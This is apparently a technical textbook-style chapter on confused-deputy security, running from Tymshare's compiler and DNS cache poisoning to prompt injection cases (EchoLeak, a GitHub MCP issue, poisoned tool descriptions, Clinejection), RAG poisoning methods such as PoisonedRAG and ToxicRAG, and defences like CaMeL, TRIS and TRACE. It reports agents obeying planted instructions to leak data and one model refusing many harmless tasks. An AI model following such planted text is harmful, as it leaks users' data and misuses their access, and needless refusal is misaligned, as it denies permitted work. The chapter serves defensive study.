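The write was allowed because the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, and the compiler could write to any file covered by either the user's permissions or its own licence. Debugging output should have been limited to files the user could write to, and statistics to files covered by the licence, but the compiler had no way to specify which of its two permissions it was using. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) use the case to show that a list of users' direct permissions leaves out what they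 can get other programs to do.

Hardy considered making the compiler reject certain file names, but users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had a right to write in SYSX. SYSX also held sensitive files other than BILL, so programmers would have had to update the compiler whenever somebody added another. He concluded that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company granted the licence. An analyst should therefore re-examine even unchanged code whenever it gains a new permission.

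Tymshare's repair was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", stating which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would then fail. The repair did not generalise, because some applications turned out to need more than two authorities and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access.

### Capabilities

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging file. A user who couldn't write to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass on, and knowing its name wouldn't help. Unix does something similar when a user redirects a program's output to a file. The command shell opens the file with the user's permission and passes the open file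 to the program, which doesn't need the file's name.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) replies to three objections to capabilities, including the claim that they are merely another way to store an access list. An access list records who may use each file, a capability system records which files each program may use, and both could be read from the same table. But the table doesn't show which permission a program is using for a particular request, and that was the problem at Tymshare. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later proved in a formal model that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

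The other two objections are that a program can pass its capabilities on to anyone, and that an owner can't take a capability back. The usual answer to the second is to hand out a capability for a small intermediary program that forwards requests, and to switch the intermediary off when access should end. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that supposed proofs of these limits considered only how permissions are arranged, and missed what a program like the intermediary can do.

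Not everyone found these replies convincing. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list thread also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper answers objections by extending the capability model. This complaint has little force against Hardy's case, which needs only the basic model. In the same thread, Meijer (2015) quotes Peter Gutmann, who thought the examples were hand-picked and the solutions theoretical. Slides from Purdue University raise the practical question of how users would share files. Hardy reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, but he worked for the company that made one of the capability-based systems.

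A more serious limit is that a program with many capabilities still has to choose among them. If the compiler had also held a capability for BILL and picked its output file by a number the user typed, the user could have confused it again. An agent built on a language model has a similar problem, because the text it reads influences which tool it uses.

### SQL injection

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's orders by inserting the name typed into a form between quotation marks in a prewritten SQL command. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a quotation mark to end the name early, and the database treats whatever the visitor types next as part of the command. The website is a confused deputy because it runs the visitor's command through its own database account, which has permission to read every customer's orders.

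Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The program supplies the name separately, and the database only compares it with stored names. If the name contains SQL, the database treats the SQL as part of the name and finds no matching customer.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites. Parameterised queries reliably prevent it where they apply, because the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value. But a placeholder can't stand for part of the command, so a programmer who lets visitors choose which column to sort by still has to check their choice against a fixed list.

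### Why language models have no placeholder for data

A language model reads instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens. Only a learned tendency makes it treat them differently, and some wording may overcome that tendency. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

Better training may make that tendency so strong that exceptions become rare. But some requests have no fixed line between instructions and data. If a user tells an agent to do what Priya's email asks, the email becomes instructions, and the agent has to decide how far the user meant it to go in following them. With SQL, a programmer decides which part is data before anyone submits input, whereas an agent may have to work this out from a single ambiguous sentence from the user.

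### Indirect prompt injection

In the earliest prompt injections, in 2022, attackers mostly typed instructions into an application themselves. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus*. The attacker puts instructions in a web page or document that the application will later retrieve, so he needs no access to the application itself.

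People now plant such instructions on the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes scans by Google, covering two to three billion pages a month, and by the security firm Forcepoint. Some of the planted text was harmless, such as requests to change an agent's tone, but some was meant to steal credentials or make payments. Google saw a 32 per cent relative increase in malicious text between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

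A planted instruction doesn't always work. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security firm Zscaler found hidden text on a website offering a software library. The text told agents to pay a small licence fee. Zscaler tested the page on an agent running 26 models, and the agent made the payment when running four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's account had received some payments, but none for the amount requested on the page, so there is no direct evidence that the page fooled an agent in real use.

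### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described an attack it named EchoLeak, which targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the email and documents that the employee can open. The attack worked in four steps.

1. The attacker emailed the employee a message containing instructions. He worded them as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter.
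2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image and thereby sent the information out.

Microsoft allowed images to load only from approved sites. One of its own services was on the approved list, and that service could forward the image request to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

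Copilot trusted incoming email as material for its answers, and the attack misused the employee's access to company documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected. Closing the route through the image address stops this leak, but an assistant that answers questions about email still has to read strangers' messages.

### The GitHub issue and the private repositories

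A month earlier, the firm Invariant Labs had demonstrated an attack on an agent through a GitHub issue, a public report of a bug or request. The agent used GitHub's official connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The user asked the agent to look through the issues in a public repository, one of which contained an attacker's instructions. The agent followed these instructions, read the user's private repositories and published details from them in a pull request on the public one.

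The agent treated an issue that anybody could write as if it came from its user. It misused the user's access token, which covered the private repositories as well as the public one. The connector worked as designed, so there was no ordinary programming error to correct. Invariant Labs recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session. A token limited to the public repository would also have prevented the leak, though the user would then need another token for private work. GitHub later added an optional mode that hides text in public repositories from the agent if the person who wrote it doesn't have permission to change the repository.

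### Poisoned tool descriptions

An agent learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's author writes. The description goes into the model's input, usually before the user has asked for anything. In April 2025, Invariant Labs showed that the author can hide instructions in the description. Its example tool appeared to add two numbers, but the description told the agent to read private keys from the user's computer and include them when it called the tool.

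The user had trusted the tool's description as documentation, and the attack misused the agent's permission to read files. A description can also change how an agent uses someone else's tool, for example by redirecting email, so a malicious tool can do harm without running. A trust map should therefore list each connected tool's author as someone who can give the agent instructions, even if the agent rarely uses the tool.

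No single fix covers all of this. Software can show users the full description before they approve a tool, although few people will read it carefully. It can also store a hash of the approved description and ask again if the text changes. The hash check stops the author from swapping in a malicious description later, as pinning by hash would have protected projects from Trivy's redirected tags, but it doesn't help a user who approved a malicious description at the start.

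### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is a coding agent that developers install from public registries. From 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, its maintainers used another agent, based on Claude, to sort GitHub issues. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) showed that anyone with a GitHub account could use this agent to compromise Cline's releases.

According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, opening an issue started the agent, which could run commands and edit files. An attacker could put instructions in the issue's title. The sorting job did not publish releases, but Khan found that an attacker could get from it to the jobs that did through a shared cache, as in the TanStack attack. The Hacker News (2026) explains that an attacker could fill the cache with more than ten gigabytes of junk, so that GitHub would discard the legitimate entries and make room for poisoned ones. The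 jobs that published Cline's nightly test versions would then load the poisoned entries and expose their publishing tokens. Someone could also use those tokens to publish ordinary releases, because the registries did not separate nightly releases from ordinary ones.

Khan published his findings on 9 February. On the 17th, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline (2.3.0) that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

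Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. That is likely, given the timing and the stolen npm token, but the AI Incident Database lists a report that describes the cache poisoning only as suspected. Khan says he tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, not on the real one.

The maintainers had trusted issue titles as descriptions of bugs, but the attack Khan described used a malicious title to misuse the sorting job's authority to run commands. They removed the job and released a clean version, 2.4.0. They could probably have kept the agent if it had only been able to label issues. A malicious title could then have produced a wrong label, which a maintainer can correct in seconds.

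### Defences that estimate

Some defences against prompt injection rely on a model's judgement. Developers may train the main model to ignore instructions in documents, mark the documents more clearly, or add a second model that looks for malicious text. These methods are easy to add to an existing agent and can make attacks much less likely to succeed, but they don't limit what a successful attack can do.

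Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector with a 99 per cent success rate is a failure in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. If each of 100 different emails had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance will be higher if the attacker learns from failures and lower if they repeat the same idea.

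Newer models resist the standard attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases with GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The Fable 5 figure is hard to interpret because the model also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps mistaking the benchmark for an attack. GPT-5.5's true rate on attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. Peters-Gill and colleagues also note that large-scale red teaming, when it adapts its attacks to the defences, has found some that work on every frontier model tested.

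A success rate also depends on which attacks the testers try. In *The Same Zero* (2026), an agent with hardened instructions resisted every attack in one set of tests but let through 1.9 per cent of those in the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark.

Filters can also block legitimate work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested four older models behind a filter from the firm ProtectAI, and none completed more than 2 per cent of its tasks, even without an attack. The filter let through almost no attacks, but that is easy to achieve when the agent can do almost nothing.

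### One request through CaMeL

Other defences limit what untrusted text can cause, whether or not anyone recognises it as malicious. The best-known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

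In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. The privileged model sees the request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends a reminder to that address. The wording of the reminder is part of the program.
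2. An interpreter, an ordinary program written for this purpose, runs the first step. It fetches the email and attaches tags recording where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter gives the address the same tags, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If it doesn't recognise the address, it asks the user.

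Suppose the email tells the system to forward the user's files to a stranger. The privileged model never reads the email, and the program has no step that forwards files. But the attacker can still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address. The check in the fourth step is meant to catch this substitution.

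CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but it uses the term differently from Hardy, for whom a capability lets its holder use something. In CaMeL, a capability is a tag on a piece of data that the interpreter checks to determine where the data may go.

### Information-flow control

The tags are a form of information-flow control, whose mathematics Dorothy Denning set out in 1976. Every value has a label, and any value computed from others gets all their labels. If x and y are two values, then

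label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ∪ label(y).

Suppose untrusted data is labeled U and secret data is labeled S. A summary made from a stranger's web page {U} and a salary list {S} then has the label {U, S}. A policy might forbid sending anything marked S outside the company or using anything marked U to choose who receives a payment. These rules apply regardless of what the web page contains.

The protection covers only what the interpreter tracks, and information can escape through a step that a program skips. Garby and colleagues give roughly this example from CaMeL. A program sets a public note to "rich" and changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the note unchanged, so the interpreter doesn't mark it as secret. The program can then send an email whenever the note is still "rich", which tells the recipient that the balance is high. An attacker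 would first have to get the planning model to write such a program, which is difficult when that model doesn't read the attacker's text.

FIDES, a similar system from 2025, has an optional exception for data that can take only a few values, such as yes or no, on the grounds that its influence is limited. But a single yes-or-no answer can decide whether a payment goes out, so anyone who enables the exception should check what each such answer controls.

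Garby and colleagues built a system and proved mathematically that its tracking is sound, including for programs that a model writes. The attack still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the plan explicitly marked some untrusted data as trusted, which the system allows because real work sometimes requires it. The proof doesn't cover the decision to make such an exception, but a person can review that decision because it appears in the plan.

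### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

The AgentDojo benchmark contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying bills and answering email, and 35 goals for attackers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while keeping comparable task performance.

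CaMeL looked less useful in a later test. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code and ran the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30 per cent, while the researchers' own competing system completed 59. The researchers had an interest in their own system doing better, and the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Garby and colleagues also found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed.

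The loss in completed tasks seems to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a different benchmark of professional tasks, with the policies switched off. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Some loss is probably unavoidable, because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data. It can't change its plan when a document is in an unexpected format, and it can't do what Priya asks in her email.

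No AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL or against GPT-5.5 without a defence, but CaMeL's result is better evidence of security. It follows from a rule that holds for any text, as long as the interpreter is correct. GPT-5.5 happened to resist the attacks in the test, and a new one might work. AgentDojo's tool filter makes the model choose its tools before it reads any outside text. In *The Same Zero*, the filter also stopped every attack, but that result is worth much less because task completion fell from 86.6 to 25.0 per cent.

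CaMeL doesn't address some risks. It assumes that the user's own request is safe, so a user who pastes in a stranger's prompt gives the stranger control of the plan. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer, so a summary could pass a malicious instruction on to a person who then follows it. Somebody also has to write and update the policies. Willison worries most about users who tire of approving actions and start approving everything.

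### When one agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database.

Neither the database agent's planning model nor the coordinator's read the records that the database agent returned. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

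The remedy is for the coordinator to send its instruction in one field and any data in another, as in a parameterised query. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the second agent's planning model sees only the instruction. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and in none with the two fields. On the professional tasks, the extra protection reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average.

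The 0.2 per cent figure comes from the benchmark's standard attacks, and an attacker who knew about this gap could target it. An analyst should therefore mark a trust boundary between any two agents that pass text to each other, even if the same company runs both.

### Whose request, and whose permission?

To find confused deputies, an analyst can list every action a component can take and identify who requests each one and whose permission it uses. If the requester and the permission's holder differ, she needs to find out what stops the requester from misusing that permission. At Tymshare, the user requested the write, the compiler's licence permitted it, and nothing stopped the user from misusing that licence.

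An analyst should ask separately who decides that an action happens and who chooses each of its details. Suppose an accounts clerk tells an agent to pay this month's invoices. The clerk requests the payments, but the invoices supply the amounts and account numbers. A forged invoice can therefore direct the company's money to a thief without containing any instruction. If the agent instead takes account numbers from a list the company has already verified, a forged invoice can only direct money to a supplier on that list.

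This check has to cover every field, including those with unexpected names. One defence tested in *The Same Zero* looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the fields in AgentDojo's email tool were named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

The safest assumption about a language model is that anyone whose text reaches it can request any action it can take, unless something outside the model prevents this. By that standard, the support assistant is insecure if it reads email from strangers, because a stranger can request any customer's records and the assistant has permission to retrieve them through the company's account.

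David C relays a rule for such cases from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from somebody, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. If it reads text from several people, it should keep only the permissions they all share. A customer is entitled to see his own orders, so an agent reading his message could still look those up, provided ordinary software had verified his identity and restricted the search to his account.

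The rule is strict, and many useful agents would break it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses designs that make a similar trade, giving up an agent's ability to do arbitrary tasks for firmer limits on what an attacker can cause. A company that can't accept that loss can have a person approve the few actions that would do serious damage and leave the rest to the agent. The approval screen should take the recipient and content directly from the pending action, because an attacker who controls the agent's text also controls how it describes the action.

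## Testing the data a component takes as true

A component can run untampered code, act only on its owner's requests, and still do harm because it relies on false information. A browser that gets the wrong address for a bank's website will connect to the wrong machine even though its code works correctly. A language model that answers from a false document has the same problem. The attacker doesn't have to plant an instruction in either case, so the analyst needs to find out who supplies the information and how hard it would be to falsify.

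### A false answer from the name system

A browser uses the domain name system (DNS) to find the machine behind a name such as "bank.example". It usually queries a resolver, a server that an internet provider or employer runs. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries the domain's own name server. It then keeps the reply in a cache for a period the domain's owner has set, and gives the same reply to everyone who looks up the name during that period. In an attack called cache poisoning, an attacker gets one false reply into the cache and can therefore misdirect all the resolver's users.

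Ordinary DNS replies carry no proof of who sent them. According to *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009), a resolver checks that a reply repeats the question and the query's identifying number, comes from the address the resolver asked, and arrives at the address and port (a numbered channel on a machine) that the resolver asked from. The resolver accepts the first reply that passes. In 2008 many resolvers always used the same port, so an attacker who couldn't see the query mainly had to guess the identifying number before the real reply arrived.

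The identifier has 16 bits, which allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, values. On average, an attacker needs 32,768 guesses. If he sends R forged replies a second, the real reply takes W seconds, and the resolver picks from P ports, his chance of success in one attempt is about

p = (R × W) / (65,536 × P).

With 7,000 forged replies a second, a tenth of a second to send them in, and one port, p is 700/65,536, or about 1.1 per cent. (The full formula also divides by the number of name servers the domain has, because the attacker must guess which one the resolver asked.)

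For years the cache limited how often anyone could try. If a resolver kept an address for an hour, an attacker got one attempt an hour, and Hubert and van Mook calculate that he would need about a week for a 50 per cent chance. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for names that don't exist, such as "1.bank.example" and "2.bank.example". None of them is in the cache, so each one starts a new query, and the forged replies also include a false address for the bank's real name server. With a new attempt every tenth of a second, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance within 7 seconds. (The two figures assume different numbers of name servers. On the assumption behind the first, the second would be about 16 seconds.)

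According to DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators, engineers met at Microsoft's offices in March 2008 to discuss the problem, and almost all DNS vendors released patches on 8 July. The patches made resolvers send each query from a random port. With 64,000 possible ports, the same attack takes about 116 hours to reach a 50 per cent chance of success. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) warns that some routers and firewalls rewrite port numbers and can undo the improvement. Random ports also don't stop an attacker who can read the query in transit, since he can copy both the port number and the query ID.

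Vendors knew this was a temporary workaround, as the coordinator of their response called it in the CircleID post *Not a Guessing Game*. The mailing-list post *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (Gont, 2008) repeats a 1995 warning from the DNS engineer Paul Vixie that even with a random identifier and a random port, it would be "just too easy to try them all". The 116-hour estimate assumes an attacker sending about 4.5 megabits a second. An attacker with a hundred times that bandwidth would need about 70 minutes, though a watchful operator would probably notice the flood.

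DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, stops attackers from getting a forged reply accepted by guessing, however many replies they send. The domain's owner signs its records with a private key. The parent domain publishes a signed hash of the matching public key, and each parent does the same up to the root of DNS, whose public key the resolver already has. ISC's *DNS Cache Poisoning Issue ("Kaminsky bug")* (2008) called DNSSEC "the only full solution". It works only if the domain's owner signs the records and the resolver checks them. The resolver's users still rely on whoever can change the domain's records or use its key, because an attacker who gains that access can publish a false address with a valid signature.

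### How a retrieval system chooses what to read

A support assistant that answers from a wiki also gets facts from an outside source, but it has to combine several passages into one answer. The software scores each passage by how close its embedding, or vector, is to the question's, and gives the model the k highest-scoring passages. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add that a second model may re-rank the best candidates more carefully. They also note that long passages bury the main point and short ones can lose their context.

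A common score is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and three passages have the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). All four vectors have length 1, so the scores are the dot products, 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. With k = 2, the model receives only the first two passages. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

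The score depends only on how similar a passage is to the question, so a false passage can score as high as a true one, whoever wrote it.

### Getting a false text retrieved and believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions a planted text must meet to change an answer. The retrieval condition is that the text is among the k passages the software fetches. The generation condition is that a model given only that text would produce the attacker's answer.

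The goals of scoring highly and supporting a false answer can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would score very highly but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore write a passage that supports the false answer, then put more text in front of it to raise the score. When the attacker doesn't know which embedding model the system uses, the added text can be the question itself.

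An attacker targeting the support assistant might plant a wiki page that reads, "What is our auditor's email address? Since March, the auditor has used this new address", followed by the attacker's address. The page contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would miss it. If an employee later asks the assistant to send customer records to the auditor, the assistant sends them to the attacker.

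Zou and colleagues tested the attack on eight language models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, with three sets of questions. For one set, Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, the database held 2,681,468 honest texts. Five planted texts per question produced the attacker's answer for 97 per cent of the target questions, although the attacker could not read the database, query the language model or examine the embedding model. Five earlier attacks each succeeded less than 70 per cent of the time.

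The models are now old, so these figures are a historical baseline, but the reason that such a large database gave so little protection still applies. The model reads only the k texts retrieved from the 2.7 million in the database, so a planted text needs only one of those k places. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the same setup and retrieves five texts per question, so five planted texts can fill every place and leave the model no true text to read.

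Fetching more texts gives only limited protection. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, fetched 50 texts, and the attack still succeeded for 67 per cent of questions in the Natural Questions dataset with GPT-3.5, an older model. Honest texts could outnumber planted ones by 45 to 5, but many of the 45 probably didn't answer the question.

### One planted document instead of five

An attacker may get only one chance to write to a database. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore limits the attacker to one text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps that limit and disguises the false answer as news.

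Their program asks a language model for the accepted answer to the question, then has it invent events that supposedly overturned that answer and a list of institutions that supposedly endorse the new, false one. The model combines these into a paragraph of up to 220 words. The program then checks whether a model that reads only this paragraph gives the false answer. If it doesn't, the program has the paragraph revised, up to twice.

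One of their examples is the question of who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise. The planted text admits that earlier cast lists credited Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts corrected an old error and that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. A model that also reads an honest cast list sees Wise credited, as the planted text led it to expect.

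Lu and colleagues tested four small open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of three sets. The system fetched five texts per question. They gave every earlier attack the same limit of one text.

| Question set | Honest passages in the database | ToxicRAG's success rate | Lead over the best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% | 5–9 points |
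| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% | 7–11 points |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% | 0–4 points |

All 100 planted documents shared one small database with the genuine passages, so on Natural Questions nearly half the database was planted. Of the five texts given to the model for each question, more than two on average were planted, and at most one of those was meant for that question. MS-MARCO, where planted documents made up about 1 per cent of the database, is closer to a real deployment and also had the lowest success rate. The questions also differ between sets, so this comparison can't show how much database size matters. In a separate test on HotpotQA, Lu and colleagues used databases of up to 100,000 genuine documents and found that ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than an earlier attack's.

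ToxicRAG's lead over earlier attacks is doubtful. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions. When Lu and colleagues compared embedding models, they ran ToxicRAG again on Natural Questions with what appear to be the same settings, and its success rate with Llama 3 was 71 per cent instead of 88. That 17-point difference is larger than any lead in the table. The results support the claim that one document is often enough to mislead a small model, but they don't show that ToxicRAG is the best way to write that document.

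These results also suggest that getting a model to give the attacker's answer is harder than getting a planted text retrieved. When Lu and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, a planted text ranked first for 90 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, but the attack succeeded for 30 to 46 per cent. With ToxicRAG, a planted text ranked first for 47 per cent of questions, but the attack succeeded far more often than PoisonedRAG did.

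### Voting on separately read documents

When a model reads all the documents together, one persuasive text can outweigh several honest ones. A system can prevent this by having the model answer from each document separately and returning the most common answer. A planted document, however persuasive, can then change only one answer.

Suppose k = 5, the model takes each document at its word, and it gives no answer if a document doesn't contain one.

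| Planted documents | Honest documents with the answer | Honest documents without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | The true answer wins 3–2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | The false answer wins 3–2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | A tie, 1–1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | The false answer wins 2–1 |

If every genuine document contains the answer, the vote still returns the right answer with two planted texts but fails with three. If only one genuine document contains it, one planted text forces a tie and two outvote it. Requiring at least three documents to agree would stop both attacks, but then the system couldn't answer the question even with no attacker. This is a serious drawback for a company wiki, where a fact such as the returns address should ideally be on only one page.

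*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence of this kind. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A few planted passages can affect only a few groups, which makes it possible to prove for some questions that an attacker can't change the result. When the answers are combined, different names for the same thing, such as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha", should count as the same vote.

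Separate reading also fails when an answer depends on two documents together. If one wiki page says which warehouse handles kettles and another gives that warehouse's address, a customer who asks where to send a kettle needs information from both. HotpotQA consists of questions like this. Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on it and found that the attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time, but the system answered only 5 per cent of questions correctly. In a smaller test with a better setting, it answered 67 per cent correctly and the attack succeeded 3 per cent of the time. The smaller test didn't reproduce the 5 per cent figure even with the original setting, so that figure is weak evidence about the method. The extra work is better established, because separate reading took 31 to 36 model calls per question, where an ordinary system needs one.

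### Filtering the documents before the model reads them

TRIS, the defence that Bin Munir and colleagues propose, removes suspicious documents instead of counting votes. It has three filters.

1. A different embedding model converts the retrieved documents into vectors again. The software sorts these into clusters, usually three, and keeps only the largest.
2. The software compares the opening of each document with the question and drops any document that nearly repeats it.
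3. A language model answers the question from memory, and then drops documents that strongly contradict its answer without evidence of a genuine update. This filter is slow, so by default it runs only when the other two disagree.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested it against PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved. They used 100 questions from each set.

| Question set | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Correct answers with TRIS under attack | Correct answers with no attack or defence |
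|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 58% | 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 76% | 82% |

Most of this improvement comes from checking whether a document repeats the question. On Natural Questions, that filter alone reduced the attack's success to 4 per cent. It works because this attack starts each planted text with the question, which an attacker can easily reword. When Bin Munir and colleagues did so, almost all the planted texts still reached the top 50, and attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 32 per cent of the time against the first two filters. Running the third filter on every question reduced this to 15 per cent, but added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer.

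Two of its limits matter for the support assistant. With only five retrieved documents, the clusters are too small to be reliable, and attacks succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time. The third filter also works only if the model learned the answer in training. When Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after the model's training, the filter removed nothing. A company uses retrieval for facts that no model learned in training, such as its auditor's address, so the filter would rarely help the support assistant.

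ToxicRAG would be a useful test for TRIS because its documents supply fake evidence of an update and needn't begin with the question. However, Bin Munir and colleagues tested only versions of PoisonedRAG, and Lu and colleagues tested no defences.

### Tracing an answer back to the text

Other defences try to find the text responsible for an answer. RAGForensics starts after somebody has reported a wrong answer, and asks a language model which retrieved texts support it. Chen and colleagues propose a tool named TRACE that looks for planted texts before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved document affects the model's tendency to continue with "Yes, the answer is:". If y is that phrase and xᵢ is the embedding of token i, the influence of the token is

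‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x)‖,

the size of the change in the phrase's log-probability when the token's embedding changes slightly. TRACE picks the most influential tokens in each document and looks for words that recur in most of the documents. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring word in place of the phrase, and raises an alert if influential words still recur. Because it needs these gradients, a company can run it only on a model whose weights it has.

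In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of harmless questions. The words it flagged included part of the attacker's answer in about 81 per cent of attacks. In a more sensitive setting, it detected 95 to 100 per cent of attacks on three of the models and was faster than RAGForensics, which detected 85 to 99 per cent. All these tests used PoisonedRAG with five planted texts per question. Chen and colleagues state that they have not validated TRACE against attacks that plant a single document, so their results do not cover ToxicRAG.

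Even a modest false-alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker targets one question in a thousand. Out of 100,000 questions, TRACE would catch 88 of the 100 attacks and raise about 13,000 false alarms, so only one alert in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE to choose which cases to examine further, and advise against blocking answers based on its alerts alone.

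TRACE raises many of its false alarms when honest documents agree. On 17 questions where at least three honest passages supported the right answer, it raised an alert in 39 per cent of tests. TRACE uses agreement as evidence of an attack and a majority vote uses it as evidence of truth, but neither method can determine from the texts alone whether several people reached the same conclusion or one person wrote it several times.

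### How realistic are the experiments?

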